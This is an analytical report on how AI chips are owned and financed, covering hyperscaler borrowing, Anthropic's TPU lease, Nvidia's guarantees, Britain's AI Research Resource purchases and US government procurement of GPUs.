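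As of late November 2026, Epoch AI's data on the hyperscalers' share of AI chips ended at December 2025. The share may have stopped rising since then, because Nvidia's sales to other customers have grown faster than its sales to hyperscalers. But Nvidia's accounts leave out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, so the five companies' share of all AI chips may have held up better than their share of Nvidia's sales.

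### The public share

Governments and universities owned about 60% of AI supercomputer capacity in 2019 and about 15% in 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. The private share rose from under 40% to about 80%, and systems with mixed ownership or substantial public funding made up the rest.

The study draws on company announcements, rankings of supercomputers and records of well-known AI models. It includes systems that had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer when they began operating. The list covers only 10% to 20% of the capacity that meets this definition, with about half of Meta's and none of Apple's. These gaps make it a poor guide to any one company, but the missing systems probably strengthen the main finding, because governments publish details of their machines more often than companies do.

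The public share fell even though governments bought far more computing power than before. According to Epoch AI's data, public capacity grew 1.8-fold a year and private capacity 2.7-fold. At those rates, public capacity grows about 34-fold in six years and private capacity nearly 390-fold.

The study's data end in March 2025, before most of the Blackwell purchases. Ownership figures also understate how much computing power public bodies can use, because a university or ministry can rent capacity on a private system.

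### Announced chips and working chips

Four projects account for up to 1.51 million of the 1.66 million Grace-Blackwell GPUs that Air Street Press listed as announced in July 2026, when only about 100,000 were in use. Humain plans up to 600,000, which could be more than a third of the announced total, but it had US approval for only 35,000 chips in November 2025. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has a target of 450,000, and a South Korean national programme has a target of 260,000. The neocloud Nscale has committed to provide 200,000 for Microsoft.

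The systems already running are much smaller. The French AI developer Mistral had 13,800 Grace-Blackwell GPUs in a cluster called Bruno, and CoreWeave had a cluster of 8,192.

Much of the gap exists because installation takes time. For the older Hopper generation, the index lists 460,904 working GPUs and only 1,328 still being installed. These figures are little help in estimating how many announced Hopper projects were cancelled, because the published summary doesn't include a total for Hopper announcements.

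### Cash, bonds and loans

Highly profitable companies can pay for chips from their cash flow, but even the hyperscalers now borrow heavily. The Bank of England expects them to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice the 2025 amount, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8% of all bonds from investment-grade companies, which are those rated as having a low risk of default. Epoch AI puts AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year. If both figures are about right, the hyperscalers' bonds fund less than a third of that spending, and the rest comes from cash, share sales, leases and other loans.

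The buyer of an Amazon bond has a claim on the whole company. If demand for AI falls, Amazon can still repay the debt with revenue from its other businesses, and shareholders lose money before bondholders do.

Neoclouds have less to offer a lender, so they borrow against their customers' contracts or the chips themselves. According to Mint's *Why Wall Street and Nvidia are building an exotic money pipeline*, CoreWeave raised $2.6 billion in August 2026 with a loan backed by its contracts with Anthropic, the trading firm Jane Street and others. The interest rate was more than 9%, up to 1.25 percentage points higher than its bankers had first marketed. Galaxy Digital, which is building a Texas data centre for CoreWeave, borrowed at almost 10%.

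Lenders disagree about how much protection the chips give them. If a borrower defaults, they can seize the chips and sell them or rent them out, but newer models may have made them less valuable. Jack Ablin of the investment firm Cresset, which owns Nvidia shares, told the newspaper that computing hardware has historically had "the shelf life of lettuce". Jensen Huang replies that customers still use Nvidia's old chips. Rents for old chips rose during 2026, which supports him, but a shortage caused the rise, and a lender would most likely need to sell the chips after the shortage had ended.

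Suppliers also give ordinary credit by delivering before customers pay. Nvidia's customers owed it $81 billion on 25 October 2026, according to *Who Pays First* (Perera, 2026), a newsletter article based on company filings. That is about two months of sales at that quarter's rate.

### Anthropic's TPU lease

Anthropic obtained its gigawatt of TPUs through a lease, which Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes. Investors lend to a special purpose vehicle, a company created for this one transaction. The vehicle buys the TPU racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's payments repay the loans. Anthropic does not have to pay the full purchase price upfront, but it commits to years of payments.

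Funds managed by Apollo led the lending, with Blackstone and several global banks. Their $34.5 billion has three parts, called tranches, with different rights to repayment:

- Banks hold $6 billion of A1 debt, which pays one percentage point more than US government bonds.
- Insurers and other institutions hold $24 billion of A2 debt, which pays 5.75%.
- Holders of the $4.5 billion of B debt receive 8.5%, but the vehicle repays them only after the other two groups.

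An Apollo business also invested $800 million of equity and in effect owns the vehicle, according to *标杆“芯片融资”交易*, 董's Chinese account of Bloomberg's reporting. The owner receives whatever remains after all the lenders are paid.

Broadcom, which makes the TPUs with Google, guarantees the A1 and A2 debt. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. If a sale raises too little to repay that debt, Broadcom pays the difference, up to $29 billion. The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 bln Anthropic chip deal* describes the guarantee as covering interest payments. The $29 billion limit suggests that it covers the loans themselves, because five years' interest on $30 billion at these rates would be less than $10 billion.

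Broadcom's guarantee makes the lease cheaper. Epoch AI compares the 5.75% interest rate on the A2 debt with the 8.5% rate on the B debt, but warns that A2 lenders accept less partly because the vehicle repays them first. The guarantee therefore lowers the rate by at most 2.75 percentage points, which saves up to $660 million a year on the A2 debt.

The table shows who would lose if Anthropic defaulted soon after the vehicle had spent all $35.3 billion on racks. It assumes that Broadcom chooses a sale and that nobody recovers anything further from Anthropic. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

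| Sale price of the racks | Owner loses | B lenders lose | Broadcom pays | A1 and A2 lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 29 | 0.5 |

The A1 and A2 lenders lose money only if the racks sell for less than $1 billion or Broadcom cannot pay. The amounts at risk are usually smaller, because the lenders release the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive and Broadcom's exposure shrinks as Anthropic pays.

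The amount Broadcom would owe depends as much on why Anthropic defaulted as on when. If Anthropic lost its customers to a competitor, that competitor would probably want the racks, and the sale price might be near the top of the table. If demand for AI fell everywhere, Anthropic would be more likely to default just as the racks lost their value. Broadcom would then owe the most while its own chip sales were falling.

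Google would face similar trouble. Anthropic is to use five data centres that the neocloud Fluidstack rents, and the companies building them have borrowed $15.2 billion. Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent. Since Fluidstack depends on Anthropic's payments for those sites, a default by Anthropic could trigger both suppliers' guarantees. Despite Google's promise, the lenders to one site, Lake Mariner in New York State, charge 7.75% interest, perhaps because construction could finish late or Google's support might not cover every loss.

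### Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio

Nvidia has made a similar promise for a data-centre campus in Pike County, Ohio, but it covers the buildings and power supply instead of the chips. SB Energy, which the Japanese investor SoftBank controls, will build the campus on and around a former uranium-enrichment site and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. The full site could support 8 gigawatts of computing equipment, and the first capacity should open in 2028. Nvidia estimates that each generation of hardware there could use 1.5 million of its GPUs and bring it $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue, according to Webull, an investment platform. For comparison, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projected that the largest system of 2030 would have two million chips.

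OpenAI, the tenant, needs a guarantor because it has no investment-grade credit rating. Nvidia first discussed guaranteeing about $250 billion for the whole site, and its shares fell 5% after the talks became public in July 2026. The agreement it signed on 17 August caps its payments at $105 billion and covers the first 4.25 gigawatts (Avcioglu, 2026, *Nvidia to invest $1.5B, provide up to $105B guarantee*). Nvidia may extend its support to the rest of the site, which would bring the total to almost $200 billion at the same rate per gigawatt.

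If OpenAI defaulted, SB Energy would first look for another tenant at the same rent and then try to sell the site, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Locks In Lease for Huge Data Center in Ohio*. Nvidia would pay only if the proceeds fell short of a guaranteed minimum. If a building had a $10 billion minimum and sold for $7 billion, for example, Nvidia would owe $3 billion. OpenAI has agreed to reimburse Nvidia for any such payment, but that promise would be worth little if OpenAI were insolvent.

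The guarantee does not start until a building is complete, so SB Energy and its lenders carry the risk that demand falls during construction. Perera reports that Nvidia expects the first guarantee to take effect in its financial year beginning in late January 2028, and that by November 2026 Nvidia had paid nothing under any of its guarantees. The contract also allows SB Energy to sell a building but keep the right to collect from Nvidia. The guarantee might then no longer protect a bank that lent to the new owner.

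In return, Nvidia will be the only supplier of AI chips to the part of the site it guarantees. Nvidia (2026) presents the agreement as a way to secure land and power for its systems. Nvidia is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy and has discussed financing OpenAI's chip purchases for the campus, which could reach $350 billion. If Nvidia financed them, it would carry the risk on the chips as well as the buildings.

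Smith reports that Anthropic, Microsoft and Google also wanted the electricity and had each approached Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, who was helping to decide which company would receive the government-controlled supply. A government that controls a site's power can influence who gets computing capacity without buying chips.

### Nvidia's $500 billion plan

In August 2026 Nvidia announced a plan with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to finance AI infrastructure. The six firms would raise more than $500 billion from outside investors over time, but the plan still depended on final agreements. They had raised none of the money when Mint described the plan that month. They hope to sell debt secured by Nvidia's hardware to pension funds, insurers and sovereign wealth funds.

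The plan is aimed at AI laboratories, cloud companies and other businesses that want Nvidia's chips but pay high interest rates. Huang said Nvidia might in some cases guarantee up to 25% of a project's cost. Broadcom, by comparison, guarantees about 87% of the debt for Anthropic's racks. Lenders under Nvidia's plan would therefore have to rely much more on the borrower and the resale value of the chips, and would have more reason to refuse a weak project.

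Nvidia also supports smaller cloud companies with financial guarantees. Kress, its finance chief, described agreements in which Nvidia guarantees them a minimum payment, according to Fortune (2026). At one site in Texas, Nvidia guarantees up to $860.3 million of rent.

Critics call such arrangements circular because Nvidia invests in OpenAI and guarantees its lease, and OpenAI then fills the leased data center with Nvidia's chips. Nvidia records the sales as revenue even though some might not have happened without its support. *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (Hong, 2026) describes the worry as one about artificial demand.

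Kress replied that Nvidia's risk was limited. She expects AI laboratories to provide about a quarter of its business in the next year, and said Nvidia could redirect its systems to other customers if a laboratory changed its plans. Her argument is good while demand exceeds supply, but it would be weaker if several laboratories cut their orders at once. The Ohio guarantee alone is not large enough to endanger Nvidia, since its $105 billion limit is less than the company's revenue in the quarter to October.

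### The case for borrowing and the Bank of England's warning

Anthropic's experience is the best evidence in favour of this kind of finance. When it announced plans in November 2025 to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. Lenders have since provided nearly all of the $50 billion, and by May 2026 Anthropic's annualised revenue was more than $47 billion. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier computing.

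Without the loans, Anthropic would have had to rely more on capacity that the hyperscalers had already decided to build. Supplier-backed financing can therefore let more companies get chips on a large scale. It is probably less helpful to buyers without a famous name or fast-growing revenue, because suppliers have little reason to guarantee their debts.

Anthropic is also an unusually successful borrower, whose revenue grew about fivefold within months of the deals. Its case shows that lenders will back a fast-growing laboratory, but it is little evidence of how they would fare with one whose growth had stalled. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone plan to finance more than 20 gigawatts of equipment the same way by 2028. If those deals follow the terms of the first lease, Broadcom's guarantees would reach several hundred billion dollars.

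The Bank of England was more concerned in its *Financial Stability Report* of November 2026. It called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said this made stress in one area more likely to spread to others (Milliken and Seers, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*). It put the total exposure of six large companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX) at just over $4 trillion. This figure includes debts, leases, purchase commitments and guarantees, and is not a forecast of losses (Faisal, 2026, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*).

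A default on one chip-backed loan could hurt other borrowers, lenders and suppliers. If a large borrower defaulted and its lenders sold 100,000 GPUs, the price of similar GPUs would probably fall. Every other loan secured on them would have less valuable collateral, even if its borrower had never missed a payment. New borrowers would have to pay more, some would cancel their orders, and suppliers would lose sales just as lenders began to claim on the suppliers' guarantees.

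The Bank did not predict such a collapse. It also said that AI investment was supporting global growth, and on the same day it announced plans to reduce the capital that some British banks must hold. But Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* reports that, according to the Bank, some private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system and the bond market, had become more selective about AI projects. SpaceX could still raise $32 billion that month to finance access to chips. A neocloud that borrows $1 billion for chips at 9% pays $32.5 million a year more in interest than it would at the 5.75% that most of Anthropic's lenders accept. It would probably also be among the first to lose access to loans if the market tightened.

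## What became of Britain's plan to buy 5,000 GPUs?

In August 2023, newspapers reported that Britain was close to ordering up to 5,000 Nvidia GPUs. Britain got a few hundred more than 5,000, but as part of a complete supercomputer that cost £225 million, more than twice the reported budget. Since then the government has also paid for AMD chips and made plans to rent capacity from cloud companies. Governments usually pay for chips from public budgets, so they do not need the loans and guarantees that OpenAI and Anthropic rely on, but their plans depend on ministers' spending decisions, which a new government can reverse.

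These purchases are part of the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a group of publicly funded supercomputers that British researchers, small companies and public bodies can use for free. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) led the programme until a new business and science department took it over in 2026.

| Purchase | Chips | Buyer | Main contractor | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
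| Isambard-AI (2023) | 5,448 Nvidia GH200s | Government, through the University of Bristol | Hewlett Packard Enterprise | £225 million |
| Dawn (2023) | 1,024 Intel GPUs | Government, through the University of Cambridge | Dell | Not stated separately |
| Zenith (2026) | AMD MI355Xs | Government, through the University of Cambridge | Dell | £36 million or more |
| Mixed-chip supercomputer (planned for 2028–30) | Several types | DSIT | Not yet known | £750 million |
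| Cloud service (planned) | Rented GPUs | DSIT | Not yet known | Up to £250 million |

### From £100 million to £225 million

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's research funding body, led the original plan. Rosenvinge (2023), in *PRESS*, summarised a Telegraph report that officials were talking to Nvidia, AMD and Intel about spending up to £100 million. The Nvidia order was already at an advanced stage.

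Some officials thought the sum was far too low to keep up with the United States, the European Union and China, according to Akin's *Report on UK Spending on AI Research and Resources* (2023), which summarises a Guardian article. Data Center Dynamics (2023) reported that civil servants were pressing the chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, for more. A review earlier that year had found that Britain had only 1.3% of the world's computing capacity.

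Press reports compared the 5,000 GPUs with the 25,000 Nvidia chips behind ChatGPT. The comparison understated the British order, because OpenAI had probably used A100s, an older model. 25,000 A100s are equivalent to about 8,000 H100s. If Britain's 5,000 chips were H100s, they would have provided more than 60% of that capacity, rather than the 20% obtained by counting chips.

The government announced the actual purchase in November 2023, at its AI Safety Summit. It gave the University of Bristol £225 million for Isambard-AI, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) got the contract to build it. Britain therefore bought its Nvidia chips through a server maker, as most cloud companies do.

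The newspapers' figures work out at £20,000 per chip, or about $25,000 at the exchange rate of the time. Isambard-AI cost £41,300 per chip, or £45,000 if the count is rounded down to 5,000. The second price is higher mainly because it covers a working machine. HPE's *UK Government invests £225m to create UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer* (2023) describes these parts:

- 5,448 GH200s, each of which joins a Hopper GPU to an ordinary processor
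- a high-speed network that lets the chips work on one job
- nearly 25 petabytes of storage
- liquid cooling and a prefabricated data centre

If the GPUs had still cost £20,000 each, they would account for £109 million of the £225 million, leaving £116 million for everything else. HPE did not give a breakdown in its announcement, so the actual split may differ. Even so, the officials who wanted more money had a good case, because at Isambard-AI's price, £100 million would have bought a working system with only about 2,400 chips.

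The second machine, Dawn, is at the University of Cambridge and uses Intel GPUs in Dell servers. AIRR therefore had two chip suppliers from the beginning, though Nvidia's chips provided most of its capacity.

Published totals for this first stage differ by £50 million. HPE described a £300 million package in 2023, while the government, in a February 2025 notice on Contracts Finder (2025), described AIRR as a £250 million project consisting of investments in the two supercomputers. After the £225 million for Isambard-AI, the lower total leaves £25 million for Dawn and any other costs, and the higher one leaves £75 million. Probably the £250 million covers the two machines and the £300 million also includes costs such as support or running the service, but neither source explains the difference.

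HPE expected to deliver Isambard-AI in the summer of 2024. The UK government formally launched it in July 2025 and declared AIRR fully running. According to Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs*, that was about a year later than planned, although an official evaluation called the set-up "remarkable" for its speed compared with other government infrastructure.

### The £1.3 billion withdrawn in 2024

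The Conservative government had promised much more than these two machines. In August 2024, weeks after Labour won the general election, the new government shelved £1.3 billion of that promised funding. BBC's *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans* reports that £800 million was for a supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh and £500 million was for AIRR. The Edinburgh machine was to be "exascale", meaning it could perform a billion billion calculations a second at the high precision scientists use for simulations.

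Isambard-AI and Dawn were safe because the £300 million for AIRR's first stage had already been distributed, according to City AM's *Government cancels £1.3bn in AI funding as spending cuts bite*. The withdrawn money was less firmly committed. Peter Kyle, then science secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the Edinburgh project "did not exist in the first place" because the Conservatives had never allocated funds to it, according to Times Higher Education's *Kyle* (2024). The two parties argued about this for a long time, but either way, suppliers had reason to be cautious about British announcements that did not yet have a budget.

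The UK government restored most of the money within a year, and AIRR got more than it had lost. In its Compute Roadmap of July 2025, the government promised over £1 billion to expand AIRR and up to £750 million for a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh. The Edinburgh machine had still not gone out to tender in June 2026, almost two years after the government shelved the first version.

### What a twentyfold expansion would provide

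In the roadmap, the government promised to make AIRR 20 times larger by 2030. Computer Weekly's *UK government plans to ramp up sovereign computer capacity* gives the target as 420 exaflops, or 420 billion billion operations a second. HPE rates Isambard-AI at just over 21 exaflops for AI work, so the target equals about 20 Isambard-AIs.

HPE's rating assumes that the chips can skip half of their multiplications, a shortcut that many AI models cannot use. Without that shortcut, Isambard-AI's peak at 8-bit precision is about 11 exaflops. Each of its GPUs is equivalent to roughly one H100, so 20 such machines would provide about 109,000 H100-equivalents. That is a little over half the capacity of Colossus 1, which xAI had already built when the government published the roadmap. Amazon's planned additions in 2027 and 2028 would provide at least 45 times as much.

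To grow twentyfold in five years, AIRR would have to grow 1.8-fold a year, about as fast as public AI supercomputers grew worldwide between 2019 and 2025. If world computing capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would grow almost 120-fold over the same five years. AIRR's share of that capacity would then fall by five-sixths, even if Britain kept its promise in full.

The target is more impressive to a British researcher. A university group that cannot get time on Isambard-AI would benefit from 19 more machines like it, regardless of how many chips Amazon has.

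### AMD chips for Cambridge

The first purchase under the new plan was an upgrade at Cambridge. In January 2026 the government announced £36 million to increase AIRR's capacity there sixfold by the spring. The UK government's *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful* (2026) names three suppliers: AMD for the MI355X GPUs, Dell for the servers and their integration, and the British company StackHPC for software. The new system is called Zenith.

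The announcement did not give the number of chips, so the price per chip cannot be compared with Isambard-AI's. The £36 million may not be the whole cost. DSIT and UKRI jointly funded Zenith, and Innovate UK's *New national computing resources to open doors for researchers* describes a separate £76 million UKRI programme for four national machines, one of which is a GPU system at Cambridge.

Zenith may also have missed its spring date. In late July, DSIT listed only Isambard-AI and Dawn as AIRR's current machines and mentioned Zenith as further capacity it had funded. The government added AMD to AIRR's list of partners on 25 August, according to the record of changes to its page on the programme (UK government, 2025). By then, all three chip companies in the 2023 talks had become suppliers.

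Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said the purchase would make British computing more resilient by diversifying its technology. A second supplier does make Britain, like OpenAI and Anthropic, less dependent on Nvidia's prices and delivery dates.

Buying from both Nvidia and AMD offers limited protection because both companies depend on TSMC and the same three memory makers, so a war over Taiwan or a memory shortage would delay both orders. Both companies are also American, so using two suppliers doesn't reduce Britain's dependence on US export policy.

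Many AI programs were written for Nvidia's software, so using several kinds of chip also means that researchers may have to adapt and test their programs before they run well on AMD or Intel hardware. A large company can assign engineers to this, but a university group with a few months of computing time may spend much of it getting its code to run. Support such as StackHPC's is therefore an important part of the purchase.

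### A supercomputer with several kinds of chip

The next machine will take diversification much further. In June 2026 the government announced £750 million for a supercomputer that would combine established chips with newer designs made for inference, and perhaps quantum processors later. The Edinburgh supercomputer is a separate project that also has a budget of up to £750 million but will mainly run scientific simulations. The matching sums have caused confusion. RCR Wireless' *UK pumps money into sovereign AI* (2026) placed the mixed-chip machine in Edinburgh when the government had not yet chosen a site.

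DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), published in July to find a host, divides the budget into three parts:

- £150 million for new inference chips, which DSIT planned to buy that summer
- £250 million for more specialised hardware in a later competition
- £350 million for chips from an established supplier, the data centre and related infrastructure

DSIT has taken a more direct role here than it did with Isambard-AI. It will buy the first inference chips itself and decide who may use the finished system. The host will provide the site and run the machine. The host must be a British organisation that qualifies for UKRI funding and has experience of running large national computing services, a condition that only a few universities and research centres could meet. Candidates had until 10 August to respond to the request for information, which did not commit DSIT to funding any of them.

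The host needs up to 10 megawatts of power by early 2028 and 20 to 30 megawatts in total by the financial year 2029–30. If all 30 megawatts went to GB200s and their surrounding equipment, the host could run about 14,000 of them, or 36,000 H100-equivalents. AIRR must add roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents to meet the twentyfold target, so it would need chips that do nearly three times as much work per watt as a GB200. That is possible by 2030, since work per watt improved about 1.75-fold from Hopper to Blackwell and two more improvements of that size would be enough.

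The inference chips complicate this calculation because a chip that moves data well can answer requests quickly even if its peak arithmetic speed is modest. DSIT could buy a very useful machine that adds less to the exaflop total than the same money spent on GPUs.

DSIT is using an advance market commitment for the first £150 million. This is a binding promise to buy a product that is not yet on the market if it meets an agreed specification. The chips must outperform the current best. New chip companies often struggle to find a first customer because buyers want proof that a chip works in a real system, which the company cannot provide until somebody buys one. The UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* (2026) says that successful suppliers will have their hardware installed in AIRR, where many kinds of users can test it.

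DSIT's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) gives two main reasons for buying this way. The department wants a broader range of suppliers because a few large companies dominate the market, and it wants British chip designers to grow. These aims can conflict, because the best way to widen the supply might be to buy from another foreign company. Raconteur's *UK AI funding* notes that the plan does not require any of the chips to come from British firms. Ministers have said only that they want British designs to form a crucial part of the machine.

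DSIT does not appear to have published a winner for the £150 million by early December, several months after the planned award. Meanwhile, the government has invested in Fractile, a likely bidder based in London and Bristol that designs inference chips. Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026) describes the investment as part of a funding round of more than £500 million. If Fractile bids, the state will have a financial interest in the result, so rival bidders will need to see that the technical tests are fair. The size of the round suggests that £150 million matters less to Fractile as revenue than as proof that a national computing centre uses its chips. A younger company would probably need the money more but might find it harder to deliver on time.

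### Renting from cloud companies

The rest of the expansion will come from renting. In late 2025 DSIT began asking suppliers about a contract worth up to £250 million and lasting up to four years. DSIT's *AIRR Expansion AI Cloud Compute* (2025) sets out a base level of capacity that would always be available, with extra GPUs on demand. DSIT wanted to rent mainly for speed and flexibility, since researchers could use the latest hardware without waiting for the government to build another machine.

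According to Salmon, Isambard-AI fell from 11th among the world's most powerful supercomputers in November 2025 to 15th a year later, while Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th. These rankings use a test of scientific calculation and are a poor guide to AI performance, but an owned machine keeps the same chips for years while new ones come onto the market. A cloud customer can switch to a newer chip when its current rental ends, if the provider has any available.

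By February 2026 DSIT had decided to use one main contractor. Its *AIRR Expansion AI Cloud Compute* (2026) describes a "managed service provider" that would rent capacity from several cloud companies, connect it to the website where AIRR's users apply for time, and handle security and support. The contractor could also supply some of the capacity itself. DSIT would choose it from an existing list of approved technology suppliers. DSIT won't have to negotiate with every cloud company, but the contractor will want a fee and will have to compete with other customers for scarce GPUs.

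Without value-added tax, the £250 million comes to £214 million, or about $295 million at mid-2026 exchange rates. At the H100 rents advertised or paid in October 2026, that would rent roughly 2,500 to 3,300 H100s continuously from June 2026 to March 2030, the longest period the contract allows. The contractor's fee, storage and support would reduce that number, though a large customer might negotiate a discount. Even 3,300 H100s would supply only about 3% of the twentyfold target, so the cloud contract is better understood as a way to give people access sooner and meet sudden demand.

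The Cambridge upgrade, the mixed-chip machine and the cloud contract total £1.04 billion, close to the "over £1 billion" in the roadmap. If all three draw on that money, about a quarter of it will go on renting and the government will have little left for further purchases before 2030.

The cloud contract also seems to be late. DSIT first planned to start it on 18 May 2026, then on 23 June. At the end of July, it still described the service as a future addition. Stotles' *AIRR Programme Lead and Design Support* lists a £498,300 contract with Red Oak Consulting that includes help refining the cloud procurement.

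In the meantime, the UK government started a small trial. Its *Cloud access call* (2026) offered around 20 small and medium-sized companies up to £400,000 each in credits to spend with approved cloud providers, or about £8 million altogether. Companies had only a week to apply. The Hartree Centre, a public computing centre, distributes the credits and gives technical support to companies that need it. At the October rents, £400,000 would pay for about 18 to 23 H100s for a year.

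Some critics of renting worry about control. An article on the University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* page describes British firms losing access to a frontier AI model overnight because of a decision in another country, and argues that renting AI from abroad leaves someone else with "the off switch". Bristol hosts Isambard-AI, so it benefits when the government owns its machines. The example also concerns a model, which a company can withdraw more easily than it can remove GPUs from a British data centre. But a foreign cloud company could still end a contract or obey an order from its own government, and DSIT's notice does not require the cloud companies to be British.

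Rising prices are the more immediate risk. DSIT set the £250 million budget in 2025, before the 2026 shortage raised H100 rents by about 35%. At the new price, the same money pays for about a quarter fewer GPU hours. Isambard-AI's users did not face that increase, because the government had already bought the chips.

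## How does the United States government obtain AI chips?

The United States government has to compete for advanced GPUs, even though it decides which foreign buyers may import them and most of the companies that design and buy them are American. In May 2026, officials said a chip shortage was preventing intelligence agencies from using the latest AI models. The Energy Department announced a 100,000-GPU supercomputer in October 2025 and was still looking for investors the following summer.

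The US government used to buy its largest computers outright, as it did with the Summit supercomputer. It now also rents computing power from Amazon, leases a machine from AMD, seeks private money for new machines and accepts gifts. These arrangements lower the government's upfront costs but give companies more influence over when the chips arrive and who may use them.

### The $9 billion request for intelligence agencies

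The White House approved a secret $9 billion request for advanced chips for intelligence agencies, according to *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, a New York Times article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer and based on interviews with current and former officials. The White House declined to discuss the shortage, and a spokesman called the leaks "selectively sourced, unverified claims".

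Part of the money is for data centres that can house Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems. The agencies had not set aside enough in earlier years to build these data centres. A rack of 72 GB200s and its surrounding equipment draws about 150 kilowatts, while a server with eight H100s and its share of equipment draws less than 12. The building therefore needs a much larger electricity supply, and it needs pipes and pumps for liquid cooling because fans cannot remove that much heat from a single rack.

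Secrecy adds to the delay. The agencies run most of their classified AI models on networks provided by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, in data centres that are physically separate from its commercial ones and have stricter security. Amazon cannot quickly convert a commercial data centre to classified work, so its spare commercial GPUs are of little use to a spy agency. A priority rating on a defence order might bring the chips sooner, but the agency would still need space for them in a secure data centre.

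$9 billion would buy 184,000 to 205,000 GPUs at SemiAnalysis's estimated price for a Blackwell rack. The agencies will get far fewer if much of the money is spent on buildings and power. The administration also moved $800 million from other parts of the budget to obtain computing capacity faster. That amount would buy at most about 18,000 GPUs at the same price.

Congress still had to approve the $9 billion when the article appeared. Outsiders may not learn how much Congress approves, because it sets most intelligence spending in classified parts of its budget bills and the government publishes only broad totals.

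### Why the NSA kept using an Anthropic model

The shortage also affected which companies' models the agencies could use. The newest versions of ChatGPT needed Grace Blackwell chips, so the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and others could not test or use those versions on classified networks. Anthropic's Mythos model ran more efficiently on the new chips but could also run on the previous generation.

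The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain threat after a dispute over the Pentagon's demand that the company allow "any lawful use" of its technology. Despite this, Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, allowed the NSA to continue using an advanced Anthropic model.

Memory is one likely reason a model might need the newer hardware. While a model is running, its numbers must be stored close to the processors. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of fast memory, and an NVL72 rack has about 13,000. A model with two trillion numbers, each taking one byte, would need 2,000 gigabytes. It would fit in one rack but would need at least four of the H100 servers, and the slower connections between those servers would delay its answers.

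Even with enough Blackwell chips, the NSA would have needed a separate agreement with OpenAI to use ChatGPT, because the company's contract with the Pentagon didn't cover the agency. The Next Web's *The US blacklisted Anthropic as a security threat* argues that the new data centres would let the agencies run whichever models they choose. The centres would solve the hardware problem, but a developer could still refuse the government's terms.

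Anthropic was close to signing a classified contract that would bar the NSA from using its model on Americans' data and omit the "any lawful use" clause. The shortage probably helped Anthropic's bargaining position, since the agency had few alternatives. But the officials also said the spy agencies were comfortable with the limits because rules already restrict how they gather information on Americans.

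### Amazon's 100,000 GPUs for federal work

Amazon plans to add 2 million GPUs in 2027 and 2028, including 100,000 for federal agencies. ExecutiveBiz reports that the federal chips will run on secure infrastructure and support work at Impact Level 6 and above, the Pentagon's standard for cloud systems that hold secret information. Amazon did not give a separate date for these chips, so they may arrive well after the shortage that officials described in May 2026.

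If the federal chips were all GB200s, they would provide about 250,000 H100-equivalents, draw about 210 megawatts excluding cooling, and cost $4.4 billion to $4.9 billion when bought as complete racks.

Amazon will own the GPUs and agencies will pay to use them. Amazon therefore takes the risk that agencies rent less than it expects, although it has a strong position once they move their classified data and software onto its network. It had already announced a $50 billion programme in 2025 to expand its government cloud services.

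More competition would help the agencies, but new suppliers need government security authorisations before they can offer GPUs for sensitive work. The neocloud CoreWeave was setting up a federal business in October 2025 and still expected to need these authorisations (NVIDIA, 2025).

### Solstice and Equinox

The Energy Department runs some of the world's largest scientific computers at its national laboratories. In October 2025 it announced two Nvidia systems for Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago. Equinox would have 10,000 Blackwell GPUs and Solstice 100,000, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025). Solstice would provide as much computing power as about 250,000 H100s.

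Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers for the U.S. gov't* reports a combined speed of 2,200 exaflops. That figure is for 4-bit precision. At the 8-bit precision used to calculate H100-equivalents, 110,000 GB200s would reach about 550 exaflops.

The announcement did not name an owner or a price, but described "shared investments and shared computing power" between government and industry. In FedScoop's *Nvidia, Oracle to build Energy Department’s largest AI supercomputer* (2025), Energy Secretary Chris Wright said he had told companies that the department could offer land and scientists at 17 laboratories, and had asked them what deal would benefit both sides. Oracle was to build the machines, but it was unclear whether it would also manage them.

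In July 2026, Argonne National Laboratory still lacked the money for a machine of Solstice's size. It asked companies and universities how they could help finance, build and use a new supercomputing centre on its site. The centre would support the Genesis Mission, a federal programme launched in November 2025 to use AI in science. According to Washington Technology's *Argonne National Laboratory seeks help, resources for AI supercomputing center* (2026), the laboratory wanted at least $6 billion of private investment in the first 18 months and hoped to largely avoid using taxpayers' money.

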